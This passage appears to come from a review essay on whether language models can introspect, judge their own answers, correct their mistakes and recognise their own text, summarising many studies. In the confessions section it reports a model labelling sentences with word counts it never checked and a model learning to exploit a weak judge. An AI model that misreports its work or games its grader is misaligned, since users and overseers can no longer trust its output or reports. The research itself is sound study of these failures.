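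Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can report your fever correctly, but you haven't introspected. They argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider with no special knowledge could use with the same or less computation. Gemini's method doesn't meet this requirement, since anyone could read the sentence and guess. When they repeated the test with newer models, the answers depended more on how odd the requested sentence was than on the model's actual temperature setting.

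Temperature is a hard case because the sampler applies it after the network has finished computing, so it can affect later states only through the words it selects. A model could still do better than someone who sees only the text by comparing each word's surprise with the entropy of its earlier prediction, since surprise tends to be lower than entropy at low temperatures. Lindsey's internality condition seems to exclude this method, because temperature's influence passes through the sampled words. The method could still meet Song and colleagues' criterion, because it combines those public words with the model's private predictions.

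Their definition of privileged access is hard to apply to language models because someone with a copy of the model can run it on the same transcript and obtain the same states with the same amount of computation. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that privileged access is harder to define for systems that can be copied than for people. Possible remedies are to give the outsider less computation or to withhold details of the model's training.

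### A checkable sense of one's own processing

Geiping's paper, from October 2026, distinguishes introspection from proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Proprioception has its own receptors in the muscles, and other people can see whether your arm is where you say it is. Introspection has no known organ, and nobody can check a report of a thought against anything outside the reporter's head. Geiping proposes a digital counterpart of proprioception with three conditions. The state must exist independently of the report, so that an observer with full access to the network can check it. The text must not directly reveal the state. Natural changes in the state must change the report, even when the text stays the same.

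The last condition can be tested in some models, even though the same tokens should give the same states. These models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and rounding differences between runs can change which experts process it. A question about which expert ranked highest for a particular word therefore has a definite answer that the text doesn't contain. Geiping trained several models on such questions, and on others about the probability the model gave to the word that came next, the entropy of its prediction, or the layer at which its preferred word stopped changing. The models learnt to answer many of them.

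Geiping's conditions don't specify how the information must reach the report, so a model can meet them without Lindsey's metacognitive representation. The claim that a model meets them is therefore easier to establish but narrower. For example, a model that correctly gives the probability of a word has shown that it can report a number from its own processing, but not that it understands why it chose that word.

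### Applying the definitions to the poem

When a model says "The poem rhymes" about its own poem, it makes a statement about the text that any reader can check, so the statement fails internality and privileged access. It isn't a self-report even on the lighter notion. "I seem to have a strong tendency to rhyme" would be one, and Comșa and Shanahan could accept it, because the tendency produced the rhymes and the rhymes led to the statement. Lindsey would still reject it, as would Song and colleagues, because a stranger could infer the same thing from the poem.

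The statement "I did not mean to write that" is about the process of writing, so it might pass. But a model could produce it in several ways. It could compare the poem with the request and conclude, as any reader might, that the writer had failed. It could produce a stock apology. Or it could consult its prediction at the end of the line, find that the word was unlikely, and report this. Only the third would meet Lindsey's criteria, and only if changing the stored prediction would have changed the statement and the model had represented the mismatch before reporting it.

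The statement "I did not mean to" would also have to be true, and for GPT-4's first poem it probably wasn't, because GPT-4 probably expected the rhyming words. An accurate introspective report would then be closer to "I gave that word a high probability despite your instruction". GPT-4 might also have formed a plan not to rhyme when it read the request. In that case, "I planned to avoid rhymes" and "I expected to write 'sigh'" could both be accurate, because they describe different states that "I did not mean to" does not distinguish.

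Geiping avoids the ambiguity by asking the model what probability it gave to "sigh" at that point. If the model answers 60 per cent and the network's output was 0.6, the report is correct, whatever we think about intentions. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, we would have to ask GPT-4, before it wrote the poem, whether it would rhyme if told not to. They would count it as introspection if GPT-4 answered such questions better than another model trained on records of GPT-4's behaviour. That result would tell us about GPT-4's habits, but not whether it consulted any internal state when it apologised for this poem.

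### The case for confabulation

Sceptics point out that novels, diaries, interviews and therapy transcripts are full of people describing their thoughts and motives. A simulator trained to continue such text will learn to produce similar descriptions, whether or not it can consult its own internal states. Lindsey, who thinks models have some introspective ability, agrees that the training data give them "a playbook" for acting as though they do.

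A fluent self-report is therefore very weak evidence that a model can consult its internal states. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has this ability, and we ask why its poem is gentle. A model with the ability says "I wanted a calm tone" 90 per cent of the time, and one without it says so 85 per cent of the time, because poets often give such reasons and it can imitate them. The answer raises our estimate only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. A test gives stronger evidence if a model without the ability can't pass it by imitation. Suppose an experimenter secretly alters the states to represent one of ten words, and a model with the ability names the right word 60 per cent of the time, while one without it guesses correctly 10 per cent of the time. A single correct answer then raises the estimate from 10 to 40 per cent.

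People's accounts of their own behaviour may be unreliable too. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for what they do and believe them. A model that learns from these accounts learns what sounds like a good reason, which may not be the real one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models, which can detect that something unusual has happened in their processing and then guess wrongly what it was.

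In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) extend the doubt to reports that do depend on internal states. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a state grew too large. It would often be right, and more accurate than anyone who could only read the text, but it wouldn't monitor its states in any interesting sense. Every computation in a network uses hidden states, and nobody thinks that a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. Singh and colleagues therefore require second-order computation, in which one state represents something about another, such as "I was guessing". They compare it to programs that can inspect a description of their own data as well as use the data. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish this, so researchers also need evidence about how the network is organised.

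They deliberately set a strong standard. They address the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states, and they accept that it is easier to meet looser standards, which allow a system to infer its own states as it would someone else's. A looser standard may be enough for the poem, because a model that reliably reported how likely each rhyme had been would have information that a reader lacks, even if it used a simple rule to produce those reports.

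Imitation does not rule out access to internal states. A model can better predict what a character will say about her thoughts if it represents those thoughts, and Lindsey suggests that the ability to report internal states may have developed partly for this reason. But it is then unclear whose states the model reports. If it is writing a nervous poet's lines, its internal state may represent her nervousness, and "I'm nervous" would accurately reflect that state without describing the Assistant. Lindsey leaves open whether models tie some internal states to the Assistant in particular. Comșa and Shanahan raise a related worry, that a model given another model's conversation will continue it as though it had been the speaker. They therefore asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single reply, so that both would more plausibly come from one speaker.

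## Do models judge their own answers accurately?

A model's verdict on its own answer could depend on the answer, on how the user asks for the verdict, or on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the model's. The verdict is useful only if it depends on the answer. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to show the model both correct and wrong answers.

### Early studies

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions, then showed each model one of its own answers and asked how likely it was to be true. On a wide range of tasks, the larger models' estimates were fairly well calibrated, meaning that roughly 70 per cent of the answers they rated 70 per cent likely were right. The estimates improved when a model first saw several other answers it had given to the same question. That year, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques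 of summaries and compared how well models could write answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what was wrong with the bad ones. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to leave out relevant knowledge they had.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using those comments, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model had to turn a hostile review of a Las Vegas hotel into a positive one, and first wrote that the hotel was "maybe worth considering". It criticised that phrase as ambivalent and wrote "a unique and affordable experience" in its second version. Across seven tasks, which also included inventing acronyms and speeding up programs, the refined versions did better than those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote directly, both in human judgements and on automatic measures, with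 gains from 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of three kinds. In the Game of 24, the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, the player colours points with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld is a planning puzzle whose actions have odd new names, such as "attack" and "feast", so that a model can't simply recall a familiar solution.

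GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then asked, in a separate query, whether it was correct. If it said no, the next request for a solution included GPT-4's criticism. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a program that makes no mistakes. They also tried giving no feedback, asking the original question up to 25 times and stopping when the program confirmed a correct answer.

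| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| Solved when GPT-4 judged its own attempts | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Solved when a program replied only "right" or "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 10% |
| Solved within 25 separate attempts, judged by the program | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Wrong proposals that GPT-4 rejected | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Correct proposals that GPT-4 rejected | 21% | 96% | 97% |

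The last two rows come from a separate test on a mixture of correct and wrong proposals. For graph colouring, only a fifth of the proposals were GPT-4's own. GPT-4 rejected correct colourings slightly more often than wrong ones, so its rejection was no evidence of a fault. Its overall accuracy was 72.4 per cent, lower than the 76.4 per cent it would have scored by rejecting every colouring in the set. GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour and claimed a link between them that didn't exist. In the loop, it therefore discarded correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. In the Game of 24, by contrast, GPT-4 was about four times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a correct one, yet the loop still did slightly worse than a single attempt.

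### Why the early results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. Almost any review can be made more positive and almost any acronym catchier, so a critic who always asks for changes will usually be right. On graph colouring, the same critic would be wrong whenever the colouring was already correct, because changes could only make it worse. *Self-Refine* therefore shows that GPT-4's comments helped improve drafts, but not that GPT-4 could tell a finished answer from a faulty one.

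The amount of work a check takes also matters. Verifying a colouring means looking up every link and comparing two colours each time, and a single mistake can make the verdict wrong. Checking whether "sky" rhymes with "sigh" takes one comparison between two common words. The earlier explanation of why checking can be easier than writing still holds for a program, which needs only a short loop to verify a colouring. Stechly and colleagues doubt that it applies to language models because they suspect that a model mostly retrieves something similar to what it has seen, in which case the formal difficulty of a problem makes little difference.

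Prompts can also reveal the answer. In the hotel example, the request for comments included a question about whether the review was positive and, if not, how to improve it, which directed the model's attention to the relevant property. A fairer comparison would put the same guidance in the first request. Huang and colleagues (2023) tried this on one task and, as Stechly and colleagues describe it, reproduced some of the gains of self-critique without any critique. Huang and colleagues also found that models' corrections became much less useful when experimenters didn't use the known answers to decide when the model should stop. If an experimenter asks for another attempt only when the first was wrong, the request itself reliably signals the error. On a four-option question, even someone guessing would then be right by the fourth attempt, as long as they never repeated an answer.

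The same problem affects Jang's question about the poem, because people rarely ask whether a poem met the assignment when it obviously did. Kadavath and colleagues avoided it by using the same wording to ask about true and false answers.

### Pressure from the user

A question such as "Are you sure?" suggests that the user doubts the answer but adds no information about it. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) measured how often models changed their answers as a user pressed them over several turns. By the fourth turn, the rate had reached 50 per cent for answers that were wrong at first but stayed at about 10 per cent for those that were right.

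The models could have produced this pattern without being able to tell which answers were bad. A model is most often wrong on questions where its probability is spread over several answers, and on those it would often change its answer if it simply answered again. The new answer may also be wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 first answers are right. At the rates above, the model abandons 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a third of those 10 changes land on the right option, the model gains about 3 right answers and loses 8. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Claude's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, did fall in every subject, and more in philosophy than in mathematics.

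Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, controlled the pressure more carefully by adding a short note that named a wrong answer and changing one feature of the note at a time. Ni tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with its hidden reasoning switched off, on MMLU-Pro questions cut down to four options. The main set contained 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening trials.

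Without a note, the model got about 1 per cent of these questions wrong. A bare note ("The answer is B") raised the error rate to 10.9 per cent in the system message, before the question, and to 21.7 per cent after the options. Adding a persuasive but false argument reversed the effect of position, raising the error rate to 67.2 per cent with the note before the question and 40.4 per cent with it after the options. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant added between 10 and 27 percentage points, as did phrasing it confidently. It barely mattered whether the authority was a professor or the session organiser.

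In these comparisons the question, the correct answer and the model stayed the same, so a model's verdict can change a lot even when what it is judging stays the same. The size of the change varies between models. Ni cites a test by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1 per cent of those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

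The second half of Ni's study is closer to Jang's exchange, because it includes an answer the model has already given. The model first answered each question, and Ni then put its reasoning and answer back into the context before adding the note. When the first answer was correct, this removed most of the effect of a bare wrong note and about half the effect of a note with a false argument, whether Ni presented the text as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution. When the first answer was wrong and the note was right, the model accepted the correction 80 per cent of the time without its earlier reasoning in the context, but only 23 per cent of the time with it.

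The model tended to keep whatever answer the context already argued for. If it had been judging the reasoning on its merits, good reasoning should have protected its answer much more than bad reasoning did. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within single replies, where the models kept defending their first word. They saw GPT-4 admit a mistake partway through an answer and revise it, but only in a limited number of cases.

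Ni's result also weakens the idea that models are particularly stubborn about their own work, since labelling an answer as another participant's protected it just as much. But the label may not have hidden the source, because both versions contained the model's own words. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama was more certain when reading its own answers, even in a user's turn.

### Continuing earlier mistakes

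Step 4 of the argument was that a speaker who has failed will go on failing. The best-known evidence for it is the corrected LessWrong experiment, in which gpt-3.5-turbo's error rate rose as the experimenter wrote more wrong answers into its turns. The experimenter had earlier concluded the opposite. In *Early Results*, he put false equations before an unfinished one, and the model never got more than 38 out of 100 completions wrong, even after 32 false equations. He thought this fitted simulator theory badly, since 32 false statements should be strong evidence that more are coming.

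The first version of the later experiment, which had mislabelled answers, seemed to support this. In *I was wrong simulator theory is real*, he argued that even the faulty data made sense in hindsight, because the Assistant had not yet said anything false and so had no earlier errors to stay consistent with.

The corrected data also bear on Cleo Nardo's claim, previously unsupported by measurements, that extravagant praise of a character makes its answers worse. Four of the ten wordings in *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* told the model that it was an intelligent AI with an estimated IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000. The experimenter had published a prediction beforehand that more flattering wordings would strengthen the tendency of earlier errors to lead to new ones, but he found no statistically significant difference between the four.

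It is less clear that the model was continuing in the character of someone who makes mistakes. Each question offered only two words to choose from, so someone who guessed would get ten in a row wrong only about once in 1,024 tries. Ten wrong answers to trivial questions suggest a speaker who knows the right answers and is deliberately giving the wrong ones. The model may have picked up a rule for the task, as it would from any set of examples, without inferring anything about the speaker's competence. That would also explain why the claimed IQ made no difference.

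No exact replication on newer models seems to exist. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each conversation, the user asks a question, the Assistant gives a planted wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without comment. This repeats until the model has to answer for itself.

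On a set of geometry problems, the three large models' accuracy fell by 37 per cent on average after wrong answers in the Assistant's turns, and by 39 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer instead. On programming problems, it fell by 36 and 45 per cent respectively. For three small open models on multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by between 10 and 42 per cent after a single earlier mistake, and by between 24 and 62 per cent after five.

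So one mistake did substantial damage here, whereas a single wrong answer hardly affected gpt-3.5-turbo. This is probably because the model could copy an earlier answer in the later test. Every question in the LessWrong test was new, so the model could continue the pattern only by choosing a new false answer. Nam and colleagues gave seven open models graduate-level science questions with four options. After ten planted answers, between 75 and 99 per cent of the models' wrong answers were the planted one. Random errors would have matched it a third of the time, since the researchers had picked it at random from three wrong options. How reliably a model solved a problem beforehand was only weakly related to whether it still solved it afterwards.

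The seven models also became more certain. After ten planted answers, the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's choice between the four options fell from 1.16 bits to 0.48. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their other answers to the same question. This makes sense when a model draws the answers separately, because agreement between them is evidence. Ten copies of a planted answer are no better evidence than one, but they still made the models more confident. A model's confidence in an answer it has already repeated is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

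The models didn't consistently treat their own supposed mistakes differently from the user's. On the geometry and programming problems, a wrong suggestion did slightly more damage when it came from the user. On controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track employees, the models reversed their position 28 per cent of the time when the opposite view appeared in the Assistant's earlier turns and 18 per cent when the user held it. The baseline was below 5 per cent.

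### The same mistake in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested the effect of the speaker's role more directly by placing the same mistake either at the end of the user's message or in the Assistant's turn, as a prefill, and letting the model continue. For example, the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" is followed by "The answer is 3." The model replies that the answer is 2 if the user wrote this sentence, but if it is in the Assistant's turn, the model often ends the turn without correcting the mistake.

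Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the Assistant's turn) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's turn).

The tests covered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 problems with errors that language models had made naturally. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time when the mistake was in the user's turn and 42.7 per cent when it was in the model's own turn, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 57 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. On the school problems, the models recovered from 88 per cent of mistakes in the user's turn and 18 per cent of those in their own.

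The comparison shows that the models had the knowledge to correct these mistakes but didn't use it. It doesn't show that they treat their own words as beyond criticism, because the two conditions differ in more than who is speaking. When a user's message ends with a wrong answer, the model is expected to reply and has a whole turn to do so, whereas after a finished answer in the Assistant's turn, the most likely next step is to stop. Tsui points out that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and therefore describes the effect as one of conversational role rather than authorship.

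Jang's exchange combines the two conditions, since the mistake is in the Assistant's turn and a question then opens a new one. Ni's study has the same structure, and there the label did not affect how firmly the model kept a correct answer when given bad advice. Together, the two studies suggest that models have trouble judging their own answers in large part because they are in the middle of a reply. The model could criticise the poem more easily once the user had asked about it, because a verdict was then the natural thing to write.

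A single word can have the same effect. When Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake in the Assistant's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average, and the recovery rate on school problems rose from 18 to 80 per cent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These tests contained only wrong answers, so they don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct one, though the results on pressure suggest that it sometimes would.

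Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by averaging the difference between their internal states when a mistake was their own and when it was the user's. Shifting Llama's state towards the user-mistake condition raised its recovery rate on the school problems from 1.9 per cent to as much as 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for real user mistakes. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

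Models would probably not have made the planted mistakes themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these. Those figures are a lower bound, since the models may have been able to catch more, but they are far below the rates for planted errors. This is most likely because whatever led a model to make a mistake also led it to approve the mistake later.

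### Training models to correct and confess

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. People who write these examples, or choose between them, prefer polished text, so the examples rarely show a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training sets. In ordinary sets, the median example had none. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

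Tsui narrowed the gap by training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of corrections, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics. The blind spot fell by 76 per cent. On the school mathematics problems, the model's recovery rate for mistakes in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. Its rate for the user's mistakes fell from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent, which accounts for a small part of the fall in the blind spot.

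Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering had little or no blind spot. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a clean comparison because the same network can run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B recovered from a mistake in its own turn 4.5 per cent of the time, rising to 79.3 per cent when "Wait" was added. With reasoning, it recovered 89.4 per cent of the time. Estimates of what a model can notice therefore apply only to the mode and prompt tested.

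Learning to withstand planted errors may be a different skill from correcting one's own. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on conversations that contained artificial mistakes. When such mistakes were present, these models did 43 to 60 per cent better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the gains didn't reliably carry over when the models made repeated attempts of their own at a problem. The researchers suggest that a model that fails at a problem may be unable to solve it, and that its failed attempts then act as bad examples for the next one.

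OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's honesty about its answer separately from the answer itself, as *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists every explicit and implicit instruction, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it broke a rule.

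One of OpenAI's examples resembles the rhyming poem. The user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its hidden notes that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, as if it had counted. In the post's version of the letter, the first three sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words. When asked for a report, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

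OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction. It would be 22 per cent if the model did so in 20 per cent of its answers, and 5.5 per cent if it did so in 80 per cent. OpenAI attributes nearly all the failures to confess to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realising that it had made a mistake.

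In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learnt to exploit the judge's weakness in its answers, and their true quality fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. The company calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

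### How the prediction view fares

The view that a critique is one more prediction best explained the effects of wording. It implied that the context determines who speaks next and what that speaker is likely to write, and the effect of "Wait" demonstrates this directly. It also gave a reason to expect that models would be worst at catching their own natural mistakes.

The graph-colouring results fit the simulator view less well. If the solution is in the context and the model only has to read it, its verdicts should at least tend to be correct, and GPT-4's didn't. A supporter of the view can reply that a predictor judges only as well as it can compute, and that GPT-4 couldn't make so many comparisons reliably. That is reasonable, but it means the view predicts accurate self-critique only once there is separate evidence that the model can do the check.

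The blind spot was also larger than the simulator view would suggest. People are lenient towards their own work, so the view allowed for some leniency towards text in the Assistant's turn, but few people who had written that 1 + 1 is 3 would leave it there. The best explanation so far is the polished examples used in post-training, which is the kind of explanation the rival view offers. That view also explains confessions better. Nothing in human writing implies that a speaker's answers will become less honest while their reports on those answers become more honest, but this is easily explained by rewarding the answers and the reports differently.

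None of these results requires a model to consult its internal states. A reader could have counted the words in the chef's letter, and could have seen from the hidden notes that the model was unsure of the counts it went on to state as facts.

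## Can models tell their own text from others'?

Experimenters test authorship recognition by removing the chat format's markers and asking a model whether it wrote a text. The wording is still evidence of who wrote it, because two models seldom give the same text the same probability.

### The evidence in the words

Suppose a text came from one of two models, P and Q. Each model gives every token a probability as it reads, and the evidence that P wrote the text is

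Σᵢ [ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − ln Q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)].

This sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the text should change the odds between the two authors. Suppose P wrote the text and gave each token a log-probability 0.1 nats higher than Q did, on average, which makes the probability about 10 per cent higher. Over 50 tokens, or about two sentences, the differences add up to 5 nats, and e⁵ is about 148. If the two authors were equally likely at the start, the odds on P are now about 148 to 1. With nine equally likely rivals like Q instead of one, they are about 16 to 1.

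Real texts vary around that average. If the sum is roughly normally distributed, its variance must be twice its mean, so about 6 per cent of P's 50-token texts would look more like Q's, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of its 200-token texts.

This calculation is also useful for predicting text. In the mixture of characters described earlier, the odds between two characters change by exactly this ratio as the text goes on. A base model that revises its estimate of who is writing is therefore running the test, and it needs no concept of itself to do so.

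To answer "Did you write this?", a model needs more than the probabilities it computes as it reads. It has no copy of Q to compare them with, and low surprise alone is a poor guide, because the Declaration of Independence is predictable to anyone who knows it. The model also has to connect the word "you" with the distribution it is computing, add up evidence from many positions, and turn the total into "yes" or "no". Pre-training puts little pressure on it to learn any of this, and post-training may instead teach it a stock reply, such as that it can't be sure.

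*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small Meta model, could pick out its own article summaries and continuations of passages. The paper also measured each text's perplexity, the exponential of its average surprise per token. On the continuation task, the model's own text typically had about a ninth of the perplexity of the human text, a difference of 2.2 nats per token. Its text had the lower perplexity in 99 per cent of pairs, so choosing the lower-perplexity text would almost always have been right. Yet the model's answers were barely related to the perplexity gap, with a correlation of −0.04 on this task and never more than 0.16 in any comparison with human writers or six other models.

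### Asking a model which text is its own

The best-known positive result comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that already included human summaries. They then showed a model its own summary beside another and asked which one it had written. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the model's confidence over the two.

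GPT-4 scored 73.5 per cent at recognising its own summaries, where guessing would score 50. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also scored above 50, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. The order of the summaries had a large effect on the choices. When the researchers swapped it, GPT-4 switched to the other summary 25 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 per cent and Llama 2 89 per cent.

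The researchers also showed the models one summary at a time, asked whether they had written it, and compared the probability of "yes" for a model's own summaries and for others'. By this measure, only GPT-4 distinguished authors at all well. But its probability of "yes" was very low in both cases, so it would have denied writing nearly all the summaries, including its own.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) offered a different explanation for successes of this kind. Its test was modelled on a bank's security questions. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each had to pick its own answer from two, three or five. One question asked for an entity with three unique attributes, which leaves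 room for personal choice, while another asked how many times the letter "e" occurs in a sentence, which has only one correct answer.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that models asked to identify their own answers picked the ones they thought best, whoever had written them. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored 50 per cent, so GPT-3.5 could distinguish them but usually misidentified which was its own. Across the ten models, weaker ones tended to pick stronger ones' answers as their own, and the order roughly matched public leaderboards. The pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

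Some of the successes also depended on mannerisms. Llama 3 70B often opened with a flourish, such as a compliment to the user, or with a partial refusal. With answers limited to 100 words, it recognised 88 per cent of its answers that contained a refusal, 80 per cent of those with an opening flourish and 67 per cent of those with neither. The last figure is above chance, so the preference for good answers and the mannerisms may not fully explain the results.

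In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82.1 per cent accuracy on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones, below the 90 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no".

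An accuracy below 90 per cent doesn't by itself show that a model can't recognise its own text. A model that identified 80 per cent of its own texts, and wrongly identified 10 per cent of the others as its own, would have an accuracy of 89 per cent even though its answers were very informative. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of its own texts that a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. The hypothetical model would have an F1 score of 59 per cent, and a model that identified every text as its own would score 18 per cent. All ten models tested scored under 30 per cent.

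When the models had to name a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would give. On the long texts, 97.7 per cent of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 per cent of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so a test using only its own texts would have made its recognition look perfect.

Bai and colleagues also read the reasoning of models that show it. GPT-5 leaned towards denying authorship because claiming it without certainty "isn't a good idea", and it sometimes dismissed the name "gpt-5" on the list as fake on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released such a model yet. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?". A model that misidentifies itself can't report its authorship correctly, however well it can tell the texts apart.

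### A direction that controls authorship claims

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked inside a model to see what its answers depend on. They first controlled for length, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct's summaries were often longer than the others and the model had relied on this to recognise them. Once all texts were cut to the same length, the model could barely distinguish its own from those of other AI assistants, though it could still distinguish them from human texts. When shown one text at a time and asked whether it had written it, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's in 57.2, 61.0, 52.3 and 65.8 per cent of cases in four collections, all but the third clearly above chance. The base model was at chance in all four.

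The base model also responded to the greater length of its own texts, but it treated length as a sign that someone else had written them. Both models used a cue that separated the two groups of text, but only the post-trained model correctly identified which group was its own. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the assistant model learnt during post-training what its own writing looks like.

They then computed a direction in the model's internal state by averaging the difference between its states when it correctly said it had written a text and when it correctly said it had not. At the best settings, adding this direction at about the middle of the network always made the model claim a text as its own, and subtracting it always made the model deny writing it. In one example, the model read a news report about election lawsuits and guessed that a journalist had written it. With the direction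 added, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

Several controls suggest that the direction relates specifically to authorship. Adding it had no effect on the answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question. Removing it cut the model's authorship claims from around 50 per cent to under 30. When the researchers added it only to the words of the text, and not to the answer, the model still became more likely to claim that text. But the texts that most strongly activated the direction without any intervention were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. So the direction seems to measure how much a text resembles what post-training rewards, which the model uses as evidence that it wrote the text.

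### Tests on newer models

These experiments used models that are now one to several generations old, and results on newer models are mixed. The clearest recent failure is on computer code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 solve three sets of Python problems. They showed each model one solution at a time, then averaged how often it claimed its own solutions and how often it said that others' were not its own. This average was between 49 and 58 per cent in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, where guessing gives 50.

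When GPT-5 was shown its own solution beside Grok 4 Fast's, it identified its own 82 per cent of the time. But GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines and Grok's 7, so always picking the longer one would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest code, identified its own solution between 29 and 31 per cent of the time against each of the three models it was paired with. Across the 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often a model's own solution was the longer one.

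Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, type annotations and variable names without changing how the programs worked. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance, and the other two followed a remaining difference in length. A simple classifier trained on examples could still tell most of the stripped pairs apart, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that the models, without such training, did not use.

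Such tests can easily mislead. In the first version of this one, models had to say which of two solutions a named model had written, but the prompt listed the models' names in the same order as the solutions. Most models scored between 86 and 99 per cent by following the order.

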